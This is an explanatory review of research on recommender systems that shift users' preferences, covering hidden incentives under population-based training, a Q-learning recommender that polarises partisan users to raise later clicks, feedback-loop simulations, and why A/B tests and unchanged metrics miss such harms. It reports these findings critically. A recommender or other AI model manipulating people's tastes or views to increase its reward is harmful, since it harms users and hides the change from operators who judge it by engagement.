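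Even when an incentive is hidden, the behaviour it encourages can occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues also don't want systems to always preserve people's preferences, since good arguments and evidence change them too.

### The two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests to find out which learning methods reveal such incentives. They called these unit tests, after the tests programmers run on small pieces of code. In each one, a system can do its task as intended or do worse now to make its later task easier.

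In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error in that round. But if the prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting a little over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, the total error falls from 2 per round to about 1.25. The system therefore has an incentive to predict above 0.5, and it fails the test to the extent that it does.

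The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the system plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next. A system that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning method to count only the immediate reward, so it should defect, and cooperating counts as a failure. This reverses the usual moral of the game because cooperation here represents giving up reward now to change later conditions. A recommender that cooperated in this sense would give up some clicks now to make the user more profitable later.

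Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. They adjust the system to reduce its error or increase its reward in the current round, without accounting for the effect on the next round.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learning systems and selects which to keep. They used population-based training, which trains many systems side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, makes small random changes to the copies' training settings, and continues training all the systems. The researchers did not change the inner learning method or the scoring rule.

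With this addition, the systems often failed. For example, one of a thousand systems might drift above 0.5 on the second number by chance. Its first number then becomes easy to predict, its score improves, and the outer loop replaces a system without this advantage with a copy of it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which contain more such outliers, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying, which give the outer loop more chances to select them.

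The outer loop takes more steps into account than the inner one, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because systems failed even when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think that the outer loop also benefits from a correlation: a system that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, and is now receiving the reward for that. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that simply maximised total reward produced cooperation when it counted several steps, but not when it counted only one. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, had no outer loop and counted only immediate rewards, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without a favourable start, it always learned to defect.

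The proposed remedy is context swapping. A hundred systems run in a hundred copies of the environment, and after each step every system moves to a different copy. If a system lowers its own score to improve its surroundings, the next system to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the comparison. In the unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

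### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article she will click, and the service puts one type at the top. She then clicks according to her interests.

The article at the top makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interests them. This represents people's tendency to choose services that suit them. The article also always increases those users' interest in its topic, an effect based on research showing that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

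The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 recommenders in each trial. In population-based training, an outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy after every ten steps. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner and ended up more accurate. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster in these trials, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

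Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its users more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused larger shifts than the others above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders respond to the incentive.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts here when combined with population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder when used alone. Krueger and colleagues believe this is because the copies of the user population grow apart. One copy may come to consist mostly of sports fans and another of politics readers, so a recommender that moves between them keeps facing a different task. The obvious real-world equivalent would be to rotate recommenders among groups of people, and those groups also differ, so this failure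 matters more for recommenders than context swapping's success in the unit tests.

These simulations show that the learning method affects how far a recommender shifts its users, though this result depended on user types starting out about equally common and on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests. The simulations can't show that recommenders shift users in the first place, because the designers built that shift into the environment. Krueger and colleagues call their environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

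### Why an unchanged metric gives no warning

In these experiments, the systems' behaviour changed completely when the researchers added the outer loop, even though the metric stayed the same. A team that checks only the metric to see whether a recommender's goals have changed could therefore miss such a change. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a metric describes only what a system should achieve. The choice of learning method helps determine how the system achieves it, though a team may regard that choice as a technical detail with no bearing on the system's purpose.

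Overall accuracy is measured only on the people who still use a service, so it can rise when poorly served users leave. Suppose a service has 100 equally active users. Its model predicts 50 of them correctly 90% of the time and the other 50 only half the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If 25 of the less predictable users leave, accuracy rises to about 77% even though the model hasn't changed. On a dashboard that shows only overall accuracy, this looks the same as an improvement to the model.

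An operator could distinguish an improvement in the model from a change in its users by keeping a frozen copy of last year's model and testing it on this year's users. If the frozen model has also become more accurate, the users have changed. This check wouldn't show whether the recommender or something else, such as an election, changed them. To find that out, the operator would need a comparison group of people who had used a different system.

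Krueger and colleagues worry most about designers who don't know that their learning method is hiding an incentive. These designers may switch methods for a good reason, like faster training, see accuracy go up as they hoped, and have no cause to investigate.

### Whether launch decisions work as an outer loop

An operator's launch meeting has the main features of an outer loop in a learning algorithm, though few of the staff would think of it that way. Engineers produce several versions of a recommender and score each in an A/B test over days or weeks. The company then keeps the best and builds the next versions from it. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so applying their results to launch decisions is an inference.

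Suppose the current feed gets clicks on 20% of its posts. A new version adds more celebrity gossip, which users find dull at first and then hard to resist. Its click rate is 18% in the first week of the test and 24% in the second. If people see equally many posts in both weeks, it averages 21% and beats the current feed. The ranking model in each version is trained only to predict the next click, and nobody in the company set out to change anyone's tastes. The new version still wins because the same people use it for both weeks, so the test includes the clicks they make after their tastes have changed.

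The effect may also be weaker in real feeds than in the simulations. Population-based training failed the unit tests most often with large populations and frequent copying, whereas a feed team tests far fewer versions and spends weeks on each. People also design the versions and discuss them before launch, and someone may object to the gossip. And if the effect on users' tastes is small, the test may not detect it amid ordinary variation in click rates.

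The automated search that some operators use to set their ranking weights is a closer match. It can try many settings without anyone examining how each one affects people, and it scores them on results that take days or weeks to appear, such as return visits. If launch decisions reveal hidden incentives anywhere, this seems the most likely place.

A longer test gives a slow harm more time to show up, but it also gives a version more time to benefit from changing its users. An operator could copy context swapping by moving people between versions every day, so that no version kept the users it had changed, but the test then could not detect slow harms.

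### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning needs no outer loop to reveal the incentive. It is trained to maximise its total reward over a whole series of actions, so it can learn to accept fewer clicks now for more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use such methods.

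"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of a person's opinions to increase engagement over the long term. A recommendation can affect what a person thinks, her opinions affect what she clicks later, and those clicks are the system's reward. Tampering is *learnable* if changing her opinions in some way would increase the expected reward. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

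To see whether a system would go that far, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" one, initially clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They also built in a form of polarisation, based loosely on studies in which seeing opposing views strengthened people's existing views. Each post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

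The recommender, trained by Q-learning, learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than before. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, whom opposing posts couldn't polarise, but it did use it on partisan users it had not been trained on.

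Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 left-wing posts follow, the recommender recovers the loss when the right-wing post raises her chance of clicking each of them by at least 1.5 percentage points.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards without a dedicated polarising phase, though some of its random posts would have polarised users by chance. Q-learning still settled on the tampering strategy each time they retrained it. This makes them more concerned, because training produced the harmful strategy even though a safer one earned nearly as much reward. An operator comparing the two recommenders by clicks would see little difference.

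Kasirzadeh and Evans considered a remedy from other work on reinforcement learning that bases the system's reward on a model of the user's original preferences instead of her actual clicks. This would remove the reward for changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep treating her as uninterested. To avoid this, the designers would need to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem.

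### Whether real systems do this

Sceptics can object that nobody has shown a deployed recommender pursuing such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans all worked with simulated users designed to be changeable. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their simulation is less useful for understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, while industrial systems mostly use a neural-network version without that guarantee.

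The evidence on real people gives the objection some support. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* reviews research on the loop from engagement to recommendations, to beliefs and back to engagement. Researchers have demonstrated each part of the loop in some context. But the effects tend to be small or to depend on the context, and the studies measure different things, so together they don't provide evidence of a complete loop. If a recommendation barely changes what someone thinks, a system gains little by exploiting the change and may never detect it among the other influences on that person's clicks.

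Even if recommender systems commonly acted on the incentive to change users' preferences, this would be very hard to demonstrate. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, an investigator has to compare the real system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. No such world exists, so even the operator could only approximate it, and outsiders can't retrain the model at all. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but a better reason to doubt confident claims that platforms' algorithms have learned to manipulate people.

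The headline example doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The retrained model had no goal, and retraining would even have moved it away from a prediction that influenced readers more, but it still caused half of the clicks it accurately predicted.

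## Simulations of systems retrained on their own results

To find out how much of people's behaviour a recommender causes, a researcher would ideally rerun the last few years without it. Nobody can do this with a real platform, and outsiders rarely have the platform's logs. So researchers write a program that stands in for the users, connect it to a working recommender, and let the two interact over simulated months or years. *Simulation as Experiment*, a position paper from 2021, notes that this is easier than following real people for a long time, gives the researcher close control and puts nobody at risk.

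Companies run simulations too. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), which describes the industry's view, calls live experiments the gold standard. But a company can run only a few at once, each may be expensive, and the results may not hold once conditions change.

### One round of a simulation

A simulation starts with a user model, a set of rules for what each simulated user likes and how she chooses. Suppose one user values coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.5. The recommender has no access to these numbers and by chance puts tea at the top of her list. She tends to take whatever comes first, so she picks tea. The log records her choice but not her slight preference for coffee. The recommender retrains on the longer log, ranks tea higher for her and for people like her, and the next round begins.

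The researcher wrote the simulated user's tastes into the program and can therefore compare them with the log after a hundred rounds, but an operator cannot make this comparison for a real person.

### Users who become more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates many users of a recommender system that is retrained on their responses to its own recommendations. This feedback loop causes what the paper calls algorithmic confounding, in which the log mixes what people like with what the system happened to show them. The simulation keeps every user's tastes fixed, so any change in behaviour must come from something other than a change in taste.

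Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each item had a fixed utility for each user, meaning how much she would get out of it, and she could judge nearly all of this in advance. She consumed one item per round, choosing by both its apparent utility and its place in the list. Position mattered so much that, by the paper's formula, she would choose the tenth item over the first only if the tenth looked more than six times as good.

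Chaney and colleagues tested four common types of recommender, plus one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that ranked them by true utility. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and watched for 50 more. In the other, they retrained it in every round for 90 rounds, after ten rounds of start-up. (The paper also mentions 1,000 rounds, which doesn't match either schedule.)

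Chaney and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them shared, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should have some items in common, so they compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

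When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This excess similarity grew over successive rounds without a matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbours, so an average over all users would understate the effect on those with unusual tastes.

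An operator counting engagement would have noticed nothing, because in the model each user consumes exactly one item per round under all six recommenders. Chaney and colleagues also tried reweighting the log to correct for what the system had shown users. In a preliminary test, this could raise utility while reducing the excess similarity.

### Interests that drift without limit

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. They asked when a user's interest in an item will move arbitrarily far from where it started, which they call degeneracy. In their simplest model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest μ to

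new μ = (1 + k)μ + b

Suppose her interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1 and b is 0, it reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.2, it levels off at 2, however many more times she sees the item. The same recommender showing the same item can therefore make one person's interest grow without limit while another's rises only a little.

Real interests also fluctuate at random, and Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this case. The weaker theorem is roughly that if a high interest always has some chance of rising further, and a low one some chance of falling further, the interest will eventually pass any limit, though it may come back. The stronger theorem is that it will never come back if each step is also limited in size and extreme interests keep moving outwards on average by at least some fixed amount.

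Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild. The weaker ones can hold even for an interest that tends to return to normal, because over unlimited time a rare run of chance events will carry it past any limit. We can therefore infer little from them about what happens within a person's lifetime. The stronger ones are a substantive claim about psychology, which the paper doesn't test on people.

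Jiang and colleagues simulated one user for 5,000 steps. At each step the system showed her five of 100 items, and she was more likely to click the ones that interested her. For about half the items, clicking raised her interest and ignoring the item lowered it. They compared five ways of choosing what to show, averaging over 30 runs. Her interests drifted fastest under a recommender that always picked the items with the strongest self-reinforcing effect. The next fastest drift came from a recommender that had exact data on her current interests, followed by two standard bandit algorithms. All four soon narrowed her strongest interests to five items. Random recommendations also shifted her interests, but much more slowly.

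The paper says that the simulated user's interest in every item must drift without limit, but its own rule for how her interest changes doesn't seem to support that. For half of the items, a click lowers her interest and ignoring the item raises it, which pulls her interest back towards the middle.

The recommender that produced the fastest drift also earned the most clicks in the long run, so an operator choosing among the five by total engagement would pick the one that changed the user most. The change would also soon stop being visible in the log. Once the user's interest in an item passes 5, she clicks it more than 99% of the time, so her interest can keep rising towards 50 with almost no effect on her clicks.

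Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a catalogue that keeps growing, so that the system need not show any one item indefinitely. But in one test, adding a small amount of noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge made interests drift faster, because the noise led it to the most self-reinforcing items. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues also point out that operators can't observe interests directly and would need a good proxy for them.

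### Penalising changes in what people want

In both of these studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how users respond. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators instead learn the rules from their logs and use them to predict, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

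One method trains a neural network on past lists of recommendations and the choices people made from them. The network estimates a user's current tastes from her history. The analyst then gives the network a list from the new recommender, simulates the user's choice, adds it to her history and repeats the process to predict how her tastes would change. The analyst has to assume a rule that connects tastes to choices, because the data record choices but not tastes.

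Carroll and colleagues needed to check the estimates against true preferences, so they tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Following an idea from economics, these users gradually shifted towards tastes that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which rewarded a recommender for pushing users towards those tastes.

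Carroll and colleagues judge whether a change in a user's tastes is acceptable by comparing it with two "safe" baselines, her original tastes and the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender. The researchers score the items she chose by her current tastes and by each baseline. The table gives the results for three recommenders. The first is short-sighted, the second is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and the third is trained the same way but rewarded on all three scores, which penalises it for moving users away from the baselines.

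| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

An operator who saw only the first row would choose the long-term recommender. The other rows show that its extra engagement came from items the user would originally have thought worthless. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few operators would launch a change that lowered it that much.

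These figures rely on perfect knowledge of the users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalty worked nearly as well. The learned model overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-term recommender, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but this estimate was still lower than the one for the penalised recommender.

The random baseline is a crude attempt to separate a recommender's effects from changes that would have happened anyway, a problem that Kasirzadeh and Evans thought unsolved. It would count against an app that led someone to love jazz if random songs would never have done so. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

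### Whether choices broaden or narrow

More recent simulations start from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 volunteers. They trained seven recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommenders each month. The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated shopper chooses an item from the recommender's list of 20 rather than having it picked by a formula for independent choice.

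The Gini coefficient, used here to measure diversity, is 0 if a shopper has bought everything in her history equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her purchases are of one item. As the adoption rate rose from zero to one, the average shopper's coefficient at the end of the two years fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means her purchases became more evenly spread. For most recommenders, though, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated on a few popular items.

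Each shopper's purchases can become more varied while the shop's total sales become more concentrated. If one shopper buys only coffee, another only tea and a third only soap, and recommendations lead all three to buy vitamins too, each has a more varied basket but the shop sells mostly vitamins. Recommenders differed widely in how they changed the similarity between shoppers. At full adoption, one neural-network recommender raised average similarity by 110% and another lowered it by 33%.

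In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, again for 24 months, with eight recommenders. At the end of the run, higher adoption mostly went with more diverse individual choices, as before, though only mildly on Amazon. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same users month by month, individual diversity fell throughout, in both datasets and with every recommender.

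The two findings come from different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. The coefficients in this table are invented but follow the pattern in the paper.

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, month 1 | Individual Gini, month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In month 24, people who follow recommendations score 0.50 and people who don't score 0.60, where a lower score means more varied purchases. But the followers scored 0.30 in month 1, so their purchases have become less varied. An operator who looks only at month 24 would conclude that recommendations broaden people's choices, and would miss that everyone's choices have been narrowing for two years.

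Comparing adoption rates shows what the recommender did, because it compares people with versions of themselves who ignored the recommendations in the same month. In the table, the recommender lowers the coefficient by 0.10 in both months. Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory, which goes too far as a description of the recommender's effect. The narrowing over time also happens at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody receives recommendations, so the recommender can't be its only cause.

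Part of the narrowing may come from how the researchers measured it. They appear to calculate the coefficient on each person's whole history, and a longer history can look more uneven even if the person's habits stay the same. For example, a shopper who buys coffee and one new product every month has bought two products once each after the first month, so her coefficient is 0. After a year she has bought coffee twelve times and twelve other products once each, and her coefficient is 0.42. A shopper who buys only bread and milk, in equal amounts, always has a coefficient of 0.

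The formula for independent choice may add to the trend, because it makes popular items more attractive to shoppers whose past purchases are more uneven. A shopper whose purchases have begun to narrow may therefore continue to narrow them even without a recommender.

### How much depends on the simulated users

Other researchers get different results from different assumptions. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, describe an earlier simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which people who relied more on recommendations consumed a less varied selection. In their own simulation, each user picks at random from a list of 30 items and rates the chosen item about four out of five. They find that two methods of promoting less popular items can keep working over repeated retraining if the operator sets them up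 well. But because the simulated users like nearly everything, the simulation can't show whether real people would enjoy the less popular items.

None of the simulated users in these studies can leave. Barlacchi and colleagues also copy the number of purchases each person makes per day from the real data, so a bad recommender can't make anyone buy less. This makes the recommenders easier to compare, but it rules out the changes an operator would be most likely to notice.

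*Simulation as Experiment* argues that methods in this field vary so much, and researchers disclose so little about them, that the results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) is more optimistic about simulation but agrees that researchers still have a lot to learn about tuning and validating it.

The biggest gap in these studies is evidence of how real people's preferences change. Chaney and colleagues kept preferences fixed, while Jiang and colleagues made up a rule for how they change, as did Krueger and colleagues for their simulated news readers. Carroll and colleagues learned the rule from data, but the data came from simulated people. Barlacchi and colleagues started from real purchases, which show what people bought but not whether their preferences had changed. To fill the gap, researchers would have to give real people different recommendations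 and repeatedly ask them what they want, much as some experimenters have done with political opinions.

Barlacchi and colleagues note that one simulated result also appeared in Lee and Hosanagar's randomised experiment at an online retailer, where recommendations made individual purchases more varied and overall sales more concentrated. This makes the comparison between adoption rates more credible, at least for shopping, but doesn't confirm the narrowing over time.

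Even a confirmed loss of diversity wouldn't prove that anyone had been harmed. Chaney and colleagues say that users becoming more alike is not inherently bad, since a good recommender will lead people with the same tastes to the same items. They could tell when users had become too alike only because they had specified how much each item was worth to each user. A man who tries twenty podcasts and settles on the three he loves and a teenager whose feed has filled up with dieting videos both see a narrower range of items than before, and their Gini coefficients could be identical.

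## Why a standard A/B test can miss a harm

An A/B test, unlike a simulation, measures how real people respond. It also assigns them to groups at random, so outside events such as an election or a heatwave affect both groups equally.

Companies rely on these tests partly because their staff are bad at predicting what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, where only a third of ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve. It also quotes an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and changed its business after roughly 10% of them. Tests also catch unintended effects. At Microsoft's search engine, experiments that accidentally raised or lowered revenue by 1% were not uncommon (Bing, 2013).

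Each A/B test measures only certain metrics, for certain users, over a few weeks, so it can miss a harm even when the engineers have made no mistake.

### When a worse product scores better

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

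To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't show whether the service is gaining or losing users. The number of queries per session (a spell of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity) is also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user the key metric, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

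This metric is safer but less sensitive. If the bug raised queries per session from 2 to 2.2 and people still came back ten times in the fortnight, total queries would rise from 20 to 22, but sessions would stay at 10. The new metric would show neither a gain nor a loss until people started to go elsewhere.

Bing's engineers could recognise the bad results because a searcher usually wants a particular answer. A feed has no such task, and people may open it out of habit, so longer scrolling and more sessions are less clear signs of whether it has got better or worse.

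Sometimes the record of users' behaviour is itself wrong. In another Microsoft experiment, added code slowed the site slightly, yet users seemed to click more. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often dropped the message that reports a click when the user left the page, and the delay gave that message more time to get through. Kohavi and colleagues could detect the error because clicks did not rise in Internet Explorer, which kept sending the message.

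### Harms too rare for the test to detect

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. By a common rule of thumb, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of users who experience something if each group contains

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

users, where p is the share and δ is the change in it. The rule assumes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

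Suppose 0.10% of users have an episode of disordered eating during a test of the old feed, and the new feed raises this to 0.12%. With p at the midpoint, 0.11%, the test needs 16 × 0.0011 × 0.9989 ÷ 0.0002², or about 440,000 users per group. With a tenth as many users, the operator would expect 44 cases in one group and about 53 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one test in three, so the operator would see no significant change. If the service has 100 million users, the same rise means 20,000 more people would have an episode.

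An operator of that size can easily put 10 million people in each group, which is more than enough to detect any harm that its logs record. But the logs don't record eating disorders, so the company would have to survey its users. If 1% of them answer, it must invite about 44 million people per group to get 440,000 answers. With 10 million per group, it would get 100,000 answers and could reliably detect only a rise to about 0.14% or more. These figures also assume that the people who answer resemble those who don't, but people who are unwell may be less likely to answer.

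An operator that knows which users to check can run a much smaller test. Suppose the whole increase falls on a vulnerable 2% of users, whose rate doubles from 1% to 2%. That would lift the overall rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. Detecting the doubling takes only about 2,400 vulnerable users per group, so each group needs about 120,000 users in total instead of 440,000. But if the team doesn't know which subgroup to check and tries 20 of them, it should expect about one false alarm by chance. It then needs a second test to find out whether the alarm was real, or a stricter threshold, which requires more users.

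### Harms that take longer than the test

The harm from a change may also build up slowly. If a new feed makes a user sleep one minute less a night in the first week, two minutes less in the second, and so on up to 20, a two-week test will record an average loss of a minute and a half a night.

Kohavi and colleagues think delayed effects are rare. Early results rest on little data and swing widely, so staff who watch a new feature closely often believe they see a trend in its first few days. One apparent trend came from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version and the true difference is zero. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other as users got used to the change. More often, a significant effect grew in the same direction, so a short test may show the correct direction of a harm but understate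 its size.

This is evidence against assuming that every good test result hides serious harm later. But it comes mostly from websites and search, where a task may take a minute, and from metrics such as clicks and sessions, so it is weaker evidence about habits that form over a year or harms that nobody recorded. The results also couldn't show a reversal that would have come after a test ended.

The same paper shows that effects can outlast a test. After Bing ended a 47-day experiment, the difference in sessions per user between the groups took about three weeks to fade. Three months after a bug gave users a very bad experience, they still hadn't fully returned to their earlier behaviour. Bing's system also reused the same groups of users for later experiments. If a group harmed by one test becomes the control group in the next, the new version will look better than it is. Kohavi and colleagues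 recommend assigning users afresh for every experiment.

Running a test longer doesn't always make it more precise. Over 31 days, Bing's estimates of the percentage change in sessions per user barely became more precise, because the variation between users grew along with the sample. For such metrics, the operator needs more users from the start. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of field tests, reports that tests at Netflix usually last several months, and that some companies test mostly on new users because experimenting on existing ones is risky. This protects established customers, but a test on new users can't show how a change affects people with years of habits. To measure slow effects, some operators keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on an older version for months.

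### Many small launches

A harm that is too small to detect in one test can build up over many launches. If a launch raises the same rare harm from 0.10% of users to 0.101%, a relative increase of 1%, it passes a guardrail that allows increases of up to 2%, even if the test measures the harm perfectly. In practice the test won't be that precise, because detecting so small an increase would take about 160 million users per group.

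Twenty such launches raise the rate to about 0.122%, an increase of 22%. Each test misses this total because it compares the new version with the current feed, which already includes the harm from earlier launches. A single test of the first version against the twentieth would need fewer than 370,000 users per group to detect the total increase. The operator has enough users for this test but never runs it.

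Small harms add up only if launches tend to raise the harm more than they lower it. If half of them raise it and half lower it, the effects roughly cancel. A net increase is plausible when teams launch whatever raises engagement and those changes also tend to raise the harm. Whether they do has to be checked for each service, and it is worth checking because services can change so often. If 10% of Google's 12,000 experiments in a year led to changes, the company made about 1,200 changes that year.

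### When the test is too small to change the service

An A/B test is meant to show what would happen if everybody got the new version. But while it runs, most people still have the old one, and both groups share the same creators and posts. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting error. Zheng and Zhao work at Roblox, an online gaming platform.

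Write D(new) for the mix of users, items and situations that develops when everybody has the new version, and D(old) for the mix under the old one. In a test that gives the new version to a share ρ of users, the mix is D(ρ). With Y as an outcome such as satisfaction, and every Y an average over the mix named beside it,

true effect = Y(new) in D(new) − Y(old) in D(old)

measured effect = Y(new) in D(ρ) − Y(old) in D(ρ)

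bias = measured effect − true effect

Zheng and Zhao call the effect in the last line "algorithm adaptation bias". They connect it with performative prediction because in both, a model changes the data that people use to judge it.

In this invented case, satisfaction runs from 0 to 100.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has the same version | 70 | 62 | −8 |
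| 5% of users have the new version | 70 | 69 | −1 |

The test shows a loss of one point, but a full launch would cause a loss of eight, so the bias is −1 − (−8), or +7. A team might well accept a one-point loss in return for more replies.

The gap could arise if the new version gives replies more weight. During the test, creators still write for the 95% of users on the old version, so users on the new version are shown slightly more arguments, chosen from the usual posts. After the launch, creators who start arguments reach more people and others copy them, so more of the posts being written start arguments. Zheng and Zhao describe this delay in creators' responses as one source of the bias. They also mention posts that need a large audience to take off, multiplayer games that need enough other players, and training data that comes mainly from the old system.

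The control group's satisfaction can fall too. If the treated users' arguments spread and lower it to 69.6, the test shows a loss of only 0.6 points.

In both of Zheng and Zhao's field cases at Roblox, the tests understated a benefit. A new thumbnail format, launched in two phases, made no significant difference in the tests before either launch, but later analyses found an improvement. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. Changes to the ranking objective showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. The paper gives no figures for either case. We can infer that a test can understate a harm in the same way, because the formula applies equally to losses and gains.

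The people a change hurts may not be in the comparison. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) notes that companies tend to judge a recommender by its effect on direct users, such as people who read a feed or recruiters who search for candidates. Less popular creators and some jobseekers may lose exposure when the recommender changes, and an ordinary A/B test has difficulty measuring that loss.

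### Shared training data

The two groups usually also share a training log. If the new version shows people more dieting videos and they watch them, the old version's model may train on those views and recommend more dieting videos too. Suppose that before the test everyone saw ten dieting videos a week, and that during the test treated users see 16 and control users see 12. The test measures an increase of four, although treated users see six more than before.

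*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm relies partly on data the other generated. The researchers looked for it in an experiment on a recommender used by millions of people. They randomly assigned whole countries to treatment or control and boosted recently published content in the treated countries. Among control countries, those whose users had previously engaged with more of the same content as users in treated countries also saw more recent content during the test, which is what leaking data would produce. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence.

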